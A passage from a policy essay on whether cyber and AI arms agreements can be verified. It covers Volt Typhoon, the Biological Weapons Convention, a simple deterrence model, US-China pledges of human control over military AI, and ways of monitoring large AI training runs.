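The American agencies had to infer the hackers' purpose from their behavior. They concluded with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning, meaning gaining and keeping access so that it could disrupt services later. They argued that traditional spies would have chosen other targets and taken more information. Once Volt Typhoon had passwords, it did little except study the network and steal the passwords again from time to time. In one case it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. In another it reached one control system and could have entered a second. In March 2024, CISA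 and its partners warned executives that the group was preparing for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict (CISA, 2024).

This inference is good but not conclusive. Spies also renew their access, and Chinese military planners would want to know how Guam's bases get electricity and water even if they never meant to cut the supply. The hackers also tried manufacturers' default passwords on control equipment, which is harder to explain as spying. Even if the agencies are right about the purpose, the norm probably remains unbroken, because they reported access and preparation rather than a blackout or a failed pump. A utility that had to shut down machines to remove the intruders might claim impairment, but that would stretch the norm's wording.

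China and the United States have each treated the other's access to their systems as a possible threat of sabotage. When China accused the NSA of hacking its national time center, it said that damage to the center could have disrupted communications, finance and power (Fortune, 2025).

### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China has denied any part in Volt Typhoon. In April 2024 its national computer virus center claimed that Western intelligence had invented the group and that ransomware criminals were behind any real attacks. According to DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, the center misrepresented reports by two American security companies, ThreatMon and Trellix, and a Chinese delegate repeated the claim in a UN working group. ThreatMon also rejected a later claim that American intelligence had made it withdraw a report, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused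 of 'false and baseless' claims about US interfering*. In October 2024 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning still cited the center's ransomware explanation, in the ministry's *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024). That explanation fits the evidence badly, because ransomware criminals have to announce themselves to get paid and Volt Typhoon went years without doing so.

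The Wall Street Journal later reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged the intrusions at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* (2025), the officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. But the Journal's sources were unnamed, and they described the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning, according to an extract in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025). Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called the story "complete disinformation" in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025).

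The reported hint would make sense, because a threat can deter only someone who knows about it. A government that wants to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan might reveal its access privately and deny it in public. But such a hint is nearly useless for verification, because the Americans could not prove to a third country that they had understood it correctly.

The Geneva talks also touched on Salt Typhoon, a separate campaign that accessed senior American officials' calls and text messages. SecurityWeek reports that Washington regards Salt Typhoon as the kind of spying it does itself, but considers Volt Typhoon an unacceptable provocation. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what the intruders intended to do next.

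### The position in 2026

Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, said in February that a group closely matching Volt Typhoon kept breaking into American electricity, oil and gas companies in 2025. Its chief executive, Robert M. Lee, said the hackers had entered the control loop, the system that runs a utility's physical processes, and that what they learned there was "only useful for disrupting or causing destruction", as quoted by SoylentNews (2026). Dragos sells protection against such attacks, but access to the control loop is stronger evidence of planned sabotage than access to office computers. In October, after another joint advisory about Chinese hacking, CISA's Chris Butera repeated the official view that actors affiliated with Beijing aimed to disrupt critical functions "at a future time of their choosing", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's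 Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026).

Later that month Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American network operator Lumen, described how Volt Typhoon had hidden its most sensitive work for about three years behind chains of hacked devices, which the researchers named Silent Train. A session began on a rented server outside the United States, then passed through a hacked modem abroad and a hacked router in America. Sessions averaged about four hours. The operators then removed their tools from the disposable relays, and they could build a new chain in under two minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). A treaty duty to help trace attacks through third countries would produce little evidence from relays like these.

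The new findings also make it harder to tell spying from sabotage. Most of the targets were government bodies, defense contractors and universities with defense ties, all of which interest ordinary spies. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that the group used Silent Train partly to take data out of victims' networks. The 2024 advisory had cited a lack of such theft as a sign of pre-positioning. Lumen still suspects preparation for disruption because the group concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas, which Lumen connects with operations in the Indo-Pacific. The same hackers may well do both, and they could use the same stolen password for either.

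A fall in detected hacking would not show restraint. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Trellix recorded 41.4 percent less Chinese state activity from April to September 2026, but warned that the hackers might have changed targets or become harder to see.

### Other protected targets

A breach of a ban would be much easier to notice for some targets than for others. The systems at the internet's core, which translate names into addresses and direct traffic between networks, serve many countries. If a state disabled them, thousands of network operators would see the failure, and many would have their own records of it, so neutral governments would not have to rely on the victim's account.

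An attack that shut down a hospital would also be obvious, since staff would have to turn patients away. But ransomware gangs attack hospitals too, so the shutdown alone would not show that a state was responsible. The evidence of who did it would be on the hospital's computers.

The Carnegie Endowment proposed in 2017 that states promise not to manipulate the integrity of financial data. Customers would know within hours if a bank's records vanished, but a small change to thousands of balances might go unnoticed until the bank compared its records with another bank's. The bank might then keep quiet to avoid a panic. Large economies depend on one another's banks, so they would have an unusually strong interest in following this rule even though outsiders could not check compliance well.

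A rule against hacking nuclear command systems would be the hardest to verify. The victim would be reluctant to reveal a break-in, and could not easily tell whether the intruder wanted to read messages or block a launch order. Discovering the intrusion might be dangerous, because a government that doubts its control over its missiles may fear that an attack is coming. Some warning satellites and communications links also serve conventional forces, so a state could break the rule while trying to spy only on those forces.

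In June 2021, a month after criminals had forced a major American fuel pipeline to shut down, Joe Biden took a broader approach with Vladimir Putin. At their summit in Geneva, he gave Putin a list of the 16 sectors that American policy already defined as critical infrastructure and said they should be off limits. The list settled whose definition applied, but it covered a great deal, including commercial facilities and two sectors that Russia was unlikely to stop spying on, government buildings and the defense industry.

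Critics of such lists object that naming protected targets implies that the rest are permitted. The UN experts anticipated this in 2021, writing that their examples did not "condone malicious activity against categories of infrastructures" they had left out. That protects a victim's legal position but leaves the political problem. A president who threatens a response over 16 sectors has told the adversary where a response is less certain. Adding more sectors reduces that problem, but nobody will believe that the United States would retaliate for every intrusion into a shopping mall.

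### Marking hospitals: the digital emblem

A red cross painted on a roof marks a hospital that armies must not attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a digital equivalent for the computers of medical services and aid organizations in wartime. The digital sign has to be hard to fake, or armies would put it on their own servers.

A design from researchers at ETH Zurich uses digital signatures. The hospital uses a private key, which is a secret number, to sign a short statement that a certain internet address belongs to a protected medical service. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge it without the private one. A government or another recognized authority signs the hospital's public key to confirm whose it is. An army that copied the statement onto its own server would gain nothing, because the statement names the hospital's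 address. The check also has to look like ordinary traffic, since military hackers would not use one that revealed their presence.

Internet engineers have begun work on a technical standard for the digital emblem, but states have not yet given it the treaty protection that the painted emblem has. If they did, it would mainly help prove intent. Attackers who entered a marked server could hardly claim that they had mistaken it for a military one, though the emblem would not reveal who they were.

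### Banning effects instead of targets

A rule can also restrict how an attack behaves, whatever its target. In *Challenges in Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* (2011), Rowe, Garfinkel and colleagues argued that such rules restrict things monitors can observe. A useful weapon must eventually have a significant effect, which they argued should be easy to notice, though they accepted that a state would prepare its attacks too stealthily for network monitoring to detect. They proposed monitoring stations at the entrances to each country's important networks, run by an international body such as the UN's telecommunications agency. They also suggested decoys, such as a fake government site next to a real one, to show which political targets attract unusual attention.

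Rowe and colleagues wanted to prohibit attacks that are hard to control, such as worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine. A worm leaves copies on computers in many countries, so analysts there can examine the code and confirm that it spreads by itself. Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage Iranian uranium enrichment, became public because it spread far beyond its target. But Rowe and colleagues also observe that Stuxnet had to spread to reach its target. States may be unwilling to give up a method that can reach machines they cannot attack directly.

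The second proposal was to encourage attacks that the attacker can undo. Rowe (2010), in *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, describes four methods:

- Encrypt the victim's programs or data, and hand over the key when the fighting ends.
- Scramble them by a recorded recipe, for example by swapping two blocks of a program and adding 13 to every byte, and later undo the steps in reverse order.
- Intercept important data and store it, so that the victim can have it back.
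- Make working machines display false error messages, and later reveal the trick.

In the port city, the attackers could have encrypted the program that controls the substations instead of wiping the computers. Their government would supply the key after a ceasefire, and the company would recover its program. Analysts with a copy of the malware could often tell whether recovery was possible, as they did with NotPetya. That evidence is public and hard to dispute, but it would not show whether the attacker had kept the key or would hand it over. A treaty could require the attacker to deposit the key with a neutral state, but someone would have to test that the key worked.

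Reversing the attack also restores only the computers. Rowe gives the example of a hospital patient on a respirator, who may die if a computer delays its actions. Reversal gets harder with time, because the victim may disconnect its machines or load the wrong backups. The promise of reversal could also make attacks more common. In C4ISRNET's *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (2018), the researcher Max Smeets said that reversibility gives a state "more options for usage", which he meant as a reason for militaries to be interested.

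The third proposal was for states to sign their attacks, using the same kind of signature as the digital emblem. The attacker would hide the signature in the malware to avoid warning the victim, and reveal it afterwards. An attack that only floods a network with traffic contains no malware, but the attacker could encode the signature in tiny variations in the timing of the traffic. The signature would also have to cover the target and date, or anyone who obtained the malware could reuse it elsewhere under the first state's name.

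Rowe and colleagues thought states would want credit for their attacks because the political effect often matters more than the military one. The denials over Volt Typhoon suggest that governments prefer to send political messages without accepting responsibility. A signature is good evidence that a state followed the rule, but a state that breaks the rule leaves the signature out, and other governments must then work out who was responsible, as they do now. An unsigned attack could therefore have come from any state, so a wrongly accused state cannot clear itself by pointing to the missing signature.

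### Which breaches would show

Breaches of a ban on worms, a ban on irreversible destruction or a rule protecting the internet's core would leave the best public evidence, because people in many countries would probably have either the code or their own record of the damage. Attacks on hospitals and power grids would be just as visible, but the victim would hold most of the technical evidence. Changes to financial data might stay hidden for a while, and an intrusion into nuclear command might stay secret even after the victim found it.

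States do not always respond to public evidence of a violation. Another UN norm asks states not to let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* points to online fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. The compounds' locations are known, but the three countries' governments have faced no consequences under the norm.

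A state could obey all rules on effects in peacetime while preparing to break them in a war. A rule that covered the preparation would have to forbid any entry into certain systems, such as the controls of power and water networks. Investigators would then not have to guess whether an intruder meant to spy or to sabotage. States would lose some intelligence, but probably less than under a general ban on hacking.

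A large campaign that broke such a rule would probably be discovered, but most of its intrusions would be likely to remain. If a state had access to 50 utilities, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of finding the intruders within a year (both figures are invented), the chance that at least one found them would be 92 percent. On average, though, the state would still have access to more than 47. A few missiles that inspectors miss may not matter, but access to 47 utilities would be plenty in a crisis. The first discovery would help the other utilities search, which is why CISA and its partners published technical details of Volt Typhoon's methods. Those utilities would depend heavily on their own logs, however, and hackers erased or altered logs in several of the Silent Train intrusions.

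## What agreements without verification achieve: the Biological Weapons Convention and pledges of human control

Most violations of a rule against entering the controls of power and water networks would go undiscovered, but governments might still decide the rule was worth having. They have signed many agreements that nobody checks. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provide, and found that nearly 40 percent provide none.

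The agreements came from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden and fall into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves. At the third, parties can raise concerns, but the agreement sets no binding procedure. The lowest level has no oversight. States made 17 new agreements at the highest level in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

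These figures are only a rough guide. Wan and colleagues produced them at a two-day research event in April 2026, counting every agreement equally, whatever it limits. The researchers list SALT and the INF Treaty among the agreements that built up independent inspection, although under both treaties each side did its own checking. The figures also show how often states do without oversight, but not how often they comply. The Biological Weapons Convention is a better test of compliance, because one of its founding members broke it on an enormous scale and later admitted it.

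### A ban without inspectors

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969. His administration thought the weapons had little military use because they act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. When Britain proposed a treaty the year before, it said that verification was not technically possible. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermentation tanks, and a vial can hold enough culture to start a new stock.

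The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether a germ or toxin is banned therefore depends on its purpose, so a laboratory may lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The convention did not create an inspection body. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nearly 190 countries now belong, according to Foreign Policy Blogs (2025).

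The Soviet Union greatly expanded its weapons program soon after signing. It set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that worked on weapons under cover of medical research. Tens of thousands of people took part in the wider program. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that account plausible for years.

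The program stayed secret until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain and described it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the program had continued in violation of the convention and ordered it to stop. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites. Western teams saw several civilian institutes, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to them.

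### The attempts to add verification

The Soviet violation gave other governments a reason to negotiate a protocol with declarations and visits. The talks began in the 1990s and ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and, in another instance of the transparency–security trade-off, that it would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefense research. The Carnegie Endowment says verification talks have been largely stagnant since then and describes the convention as essentially a "gentleman's agreement".

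In 2022 the members created a working group to consider verification and six other topics. By the end of August 2026 it had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That percentage overstates the group's progress. If the members reject the report as a whole, no state has to stand by any paragraph it accepted earlier. On verification, the draft would mainly create another working group to develop measures, possibly including legally binding ones. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to every member.

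The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. It has five negotiating days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement.

In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a longtime participant in the convention's meetings, no document explained the plan. In December, the American under secretary for arms control described how AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports and flag worrying research. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to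 AI. Software could well help analysts sort through declarations and scientific papers, but it would be little help with an undeclared laboratory that inspectors could not enter.

### Cover for a cheat, or a norm

Critics of unverified treaties can argue that the convention gave the Soviet Union cover. Its diplomats could point to their country's signature when asked about Sverdlovsk. Western governments had given up their own biological weapons, and may have looked less hard for Soviet ones because a treaty existed. But the United States lost less than this argument suggests, because Nixon had renounced biological weapons before the treaty and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

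Without inspections, the United States could not catch the Soviet Union cheating or convince Soviet scientists that it was complying itself. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and had assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their program better.

Many commentators had feared that biological weapons would become widespread. CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit for the fact that they did not. Governments no longer claim a right to have such weapons, and those that have built them since have done so in secret. The convention also requires its members to enforce the ban at home. Britain passed a law for this in 1974, and the United States made developing or possessing biological weapons a federal crime in 1990. An American scientist who was asked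 to develop one would now be committing a crime by complying, and so has a good reason to refuse or to seek legal advice.

The number of members supports neither argument, since most would probably never have started a program even without the treaty. Individual cases are mixed. South Africa joined in 1975 and ran a secret program in the 1980s. Iraq had signed but not ratified the treaty when it built biological weapons in the same decade.

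The most useful evidence would be records from governments that considered a program and dropped it. The convention probably changed little if their officials wrote that germs made poor weapons, but it had some effect if they worried about breaking a treaty or about the scandal of being caught. Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison, because until 1997 the main treaty in force banned using them but not owning them. More states are known to have built chemical arsenals than biological ones in those years. But armies also found chemical weapons more useful, and biological programs are easier to hide, so outsiders may have missed some.

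Soviet records could test the claim that the convention did harm. If they showed that Moscow expanded its program because the Americans had stopped, the unverified ban would have been worse than no ban. But according to Alibek, Soviet officials believed the Americans were still making these weapons. If so, they would probably have wanted the program with or without a treaty.

### When a state keeps a promise nobody checks

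Both accounts of the convention may be right, about different states. A simple model shows how. Suppose that a state gains g if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses c if it is caught, and that the chance of being caught is q. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − q)g and its expected loss is qc, so it complies when

qc > (1 − q)g

Dividing by (1 − q) shows that the state will give up any gain smaller than qc/(1 − q). If the loss from being caught (c) is 100 units and the chance of being caught (q) is 50 percent, the state will give up any gain below 100. That threshold falls to about 11 when the chance is 10 percent, and to about 1 when it is 1 percent. As q approaches zero, the state will comply only with limits on things that are worth almost nothing to it.

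This fits the early history of the convention fairly well. American officials saw little to gain from germ weapons and complied. Soviet officials saw a great deal to gain and could expect to keep the secret for years. They also had little to fear from exposure, because the Security Council could not act against them. Better detection would have helped only if other states had also found a way to increase c.

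The chance of being caught also differs between countries. Congressional budget hearings, newspapers, or employees who talk to either could expose a secret American program. If that program had a 20 percent chance of exposure and a Soviet one had a 2 percent chance (both figures are invented), then with c at 100 the United States would give up gains of up to 25 and the Soviet Union only gains of up to 2. An unverified treaty can therefore constrain an open society far more than a closed one, which is probably the best argument against signing such a treaty with a closed society about an important weapon.

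**Reputation** deters cheating best where people can see the violation. A state caught cheating loses more than the agreement, because other governments will trust it less in every later negotiation. If this raises its loss to 300 instead of 100, a state with a 10 percent chance of being caught will give up gains of up to 33 instead of 11. At a 1 percent chance, it will still give up only about 3, because the larger loss is so unlikely.

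A group of states negotiated a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after starting talks outside the UN forum where any country could block a decision. Wan and colleagues report that 111 states signed the treaty and that it has damaged the reputations of those who use the weapons. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons. A secret exploit, however, leaves no evidence comparable to the unexploded bombs that journalists can photograph.

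**Reciprocity** works in a similar way. If each side values the other's restraint, a state that cheats risks losing it, and that loss is part of c. This also depends on the other side finding out. Reciprocity can even undermine an unverified agreement, because a state that suspects its rival of cheating thinks it has less to lose and more to gain by cheating too, which is roughly the position Alibek and his colleagues were in.

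Deterrents that don't depend on detection are more reliable. They include the cost of the program, the danger to the state's own people and the difficulty of finding officials willing to break the law. If these add up to k, the state complies when qc + k > (1 − q)g. The table gives the largest gain the state would give up, again with c at 100.

| Chance of being caught | Largest gain given up, k = 0 | Largest gain given up, k = 5 |
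|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 110 |
| 20% | 25 | 31 |
| 10% | 11 | 17 |
| 1% | 1 | 6 |

The extra cost of 5 hardly matters when the chance of being caught is 50 percent, but it makes the promise six times as strong when the chance is 1 percent. This may be the best argument for the convention's effect on national law, since a law that makes it harder to staff weapons work raises k without foreign inspectors.

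Cheating can also be easier to deter when it takes a long time. If a program has a 1 percent chance of exposure each year, independent of earlier years, it has an 18 percent chance over twenty years. A state that had to cheat for that long before gaining anything would give up gains of up to 22 rather than risk exposure, compared with 1 for a one-year program. Biopreparat needed many people for many years, and one of them eventually left, whereas a few programmers with an exploit may need only weeks.

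The model treats a government as a single actor that weighs its choices carefully, but a ministry may cheat without telling the president. The numbers are also invented and could differ greatly from what real officials believe. The model is useful mainly for showing which of these quantities an agreement would have to change.

### The nuclear reductions of 1991–1992

The United States and Russia made some of their largest nuclear reductions without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land missiles from abroad and destroy them. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended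 them in January 1992. By comparison, the START treaty, which Bush and Gorbachev had signed on 31 July 1991, took nine years to negotiate.

Neither side gave the other a list of these weapons or a right to inspect them. The American withdrawals were fairly easy to follow because they took place on allied territory and Congress paid for them, but outsiders knew much less about the Russian ones. American officials later accused Russia of keeping some of the army warheads it had promised to eliminate, and nobody could settle the matter because there was no agreed starting figure. Neither government had promised to keep the limits forever, and the United States has since begun developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines.

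The announcements still achieved a great deal, mainly because g was small. Many of the American shells were in West Germany, and their range was so short that they would probably have exploded on German soil. By 1991 the Soviet army was going home. Keeping the weapons was also dangerous whether or not the other side found out. The Soviet Union was breaking apart, and both governments feared that someone would steal a warhead or that a new republic would keep some. Parallel announcements worked because each side wanted to get rid of the weapons anyway and mostly needed to know that the other would not take advantage. Such announcements would have been a poor way to limit the long-range missiles that both sides still valued.

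### Two pledges of human control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a similar promise in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

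Neither government could check the other's compliance without seeing its nuclear command system, which both guard more closely than almost anything else. So q is close to zero. But g is probably very small too, since few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. A government might see some advantage in automatic retaliation if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders. Even then, a false alarm could lead to its own country's destruction, and it would bear that risk even if nobody else knew about the system. For these reasons, both governments will probably keep the pledge, but they would probably have kept humans in control without it.

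The statement also doesn't cover warning systems or how long a person must have to think. If software tells a president that missiles are on the way and he has six minutes to respond, he still controls the decision, but almost everything he knows about the situation comes from the machine.

The understanding between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader and vaguer. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made it public the next day on CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions. One says people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other says "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would require a person to take part whenever a defensive gun selected a target, while the second would allow a person to approve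 an offensive and leave the rest to software.

No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In its readout, China promised more cooperation on AI. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Those words do not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. The public record is therefore mostly the account of one American official, who is not responsible for the armed forces.

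Whether the understanding can hold depends on what "involved" means. If a single approval at the start of an operation is enough, both armies can easily comply, and the promise changes little. If a person has to judge each target, the gain from cheating could be large. If 60 drones approach a ship over five minutes, an officer who reviews them one at a time has five seconds for each, and a rival whose software fires without approval has an advantage. The same weapon can be switched between these modes by changing its settings, and no satellite would show the change.

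Wan and colleagues give an example of how little human involvement may guarantee. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, killing 168 people according to Iranian authorities. The likely cause, according to a Military Times investigation that Wan and colleagues cite, was old data in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, which still listed the site as military. People took part in the decision but, in Wan and colleagues' view, effectively deferred to the software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

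A clearer text could fix part of this without inspectors. The two governments could specify which decisions they mean and write the rule into their own military regulations, so that an officer who ignored it would be disobeying orders. That would raise k, at least in an army whose lawyers and courts enforce its regulations. Each government would still have to trust that the other was enforcing the rule.

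### Which promises on hacking and AI could hold

By the same reasoning, a promise not to disable the systems at the internet's core has a fair chance of being kept. Most states depend on those systems themselves, so an attacker would share the damage, and network operators everywhere would notice the attack. States have some of the same reasons to keep a promise not to release malware that spreads by itself, but those reasons may not be enough. If Russia released NotPetya, as it is accused of doing, it accepted the risk that the malware would hit Russian companies.

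A promise to share warnings can also survive without inspectors if both sides want the information. One example is the AI safety channel described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Even without an inspection clause, q can be above zero. The 2015 accord on commercial hacking had no such clause, but the victims' security firms could see many of the break-ins.

Promises to give up zero-day exploits, or to stay out of a rival's power grid, look much weaker. Breaking them could bring a large advantage in a war, keeping one more exploit takes few resources, and violations are unlikely to be discovered. Governments could still use such a promise to set their own policy or to justify a response when a violation is discovered, but they should not plan their defenses assuming that the other side is keeping it.

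A promise to stop training more powerful AI models would be even harder to sustain on trust, because each government may believe that the leader will gain a lasting military and economic advantage. If a state valued that advantage at 500 and expected to lose 100 if caught, it would comply only if its chance of being caught were above 83 percent.

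## Whether AI limits are easier to verify: monitoring training compute

A large training run is much harder to hide than an exploit, for which nobody could claim an 83 percent chance of detection. Several research groups have worked out how outsiders might monitor large training runs.

Daley uses a simple rule as his test case. The United States and China would declare in advance all training runs above a set amount of computing and let monitors follow each one. The agreement would ban undeclared runs above that amount. Both countries could keep developing AI, so each would mainly gain warning of the other's progress.

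Some laws already set such thresholds for training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, made developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. California's law uses the same figure, and the European Union requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10^25 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), named after the type of chip that does most AI training, compares eight proposals for international control. Four would ban training above a fixed limit, set between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP depending on the proposal.

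### What a large run needs

During training, chips repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, as it processes text. A standard estimate is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, which is a word or part of one. A model with a trillion weights that trains on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose a developer wants to finish this run in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. An Nvidia H100, the chip that much of this research uses as its yardstick, might do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is about 40 percent of its rated speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The developer then needs:

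10^26 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 seconds × 4 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 32,000 chips

32,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 45 megawatts

The 1.4 kilowatts include each chip's share of the servers, network and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of about 1 kilowatt per chip, which would give a total of 32 megawatts. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, so the site also needs a large cooling plant.

The chips are hard to get secretly. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A hacking team doesn't need such chips. The operators in the port city had a few computers and a rented server, so nobody could have found them by counting chips or looking for cooling towers.

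Still, the 32,000 chips in this run would be only 0.16 percent of the world's stock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips by the research group Epoch AI. If monitors accounted for 99 percent of them, the rest would be enough for six such runs at once.

### Checking a declared run

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), monitors have to confirm both that declared computing was what the developer claimed and that nobody did undeclared computing, in known data centers or hidden ones. The paper proposes six layers of checks, each of which could, in its full form, verify compliance by itself.

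| Layer | What it would check | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which programs and data the chips used | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Mostly designs |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the chips did more than declared | Tests on single chips |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations known to staff | Usable now |
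| Interviews with staff | Violations known to staff | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Declared and hidden sites | Already in use |

Suppose an American company declares the 10^26 run. Inspectors first visit the data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say governments could start this immediately if they allowed the visits. Future chips might also report their location. A server would send a chip a question, and the chip would sign its answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server. But anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place.

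The next check is attestation, in which a chip gives cryptographic proof of what it is or what it has run. The Chinese government would have to trust a chip that an American company designed, and Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges. A possible solution is a separate guard processor that both governments have examined, in a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and fit existing chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training among the things that treaty proposals depend on but that do not exist in a good enough form.

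Monitors could also repeat parts of the run. The company would save the weights at regular intervals. The monitors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training in each, and compare the resulting weights with the company's saved copy. If the company divided its run into 1,000 intervals and falsified 50 of them, repeating 50 random intervals would have about a 93 percent chance of exposing at least one false one. This would take about 1,600 chips for 90 days. It would be harder to provide a data center that both governments trust with the company's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

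Repeating samples of the declared work shows that it took place, but the same building may also have done other work. Monitors would therefore add up chip-hours. The 10^26 run takes about 69 million of them. A data center with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so if monitors can explain 70 percent, too few chip-hours remain for a second run of that size. Over a year, the unexplained 30 percent would be enough for three more runs. To rule out even one, monitors would have to explain about 92 percent of the year's chip-hours.

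The chips in a large training run must constantly exchange updates to the weights, while a finished model answering questions sends out little more than text. Network monitoring relies on this difference. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could answer users but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record everything entering or leaving a cluster for later checking, but the paper does not cover undeclared sites.

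The remaining layers depend on people. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside the SS-20 plant they monitored at Votkinsk in Russia. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe this example in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. For AI, they recommend continuous remote monitoring, with visits to investigate anomalies. They expect inspectors to be hard to find because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

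Staff can report things that no instrument measures, and Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs need no new technology. How well these programs work depends on how many employees know of the violation and how loyal those employees are. A state could make reports less likely by assigning the work to people it trusts and watches closely.

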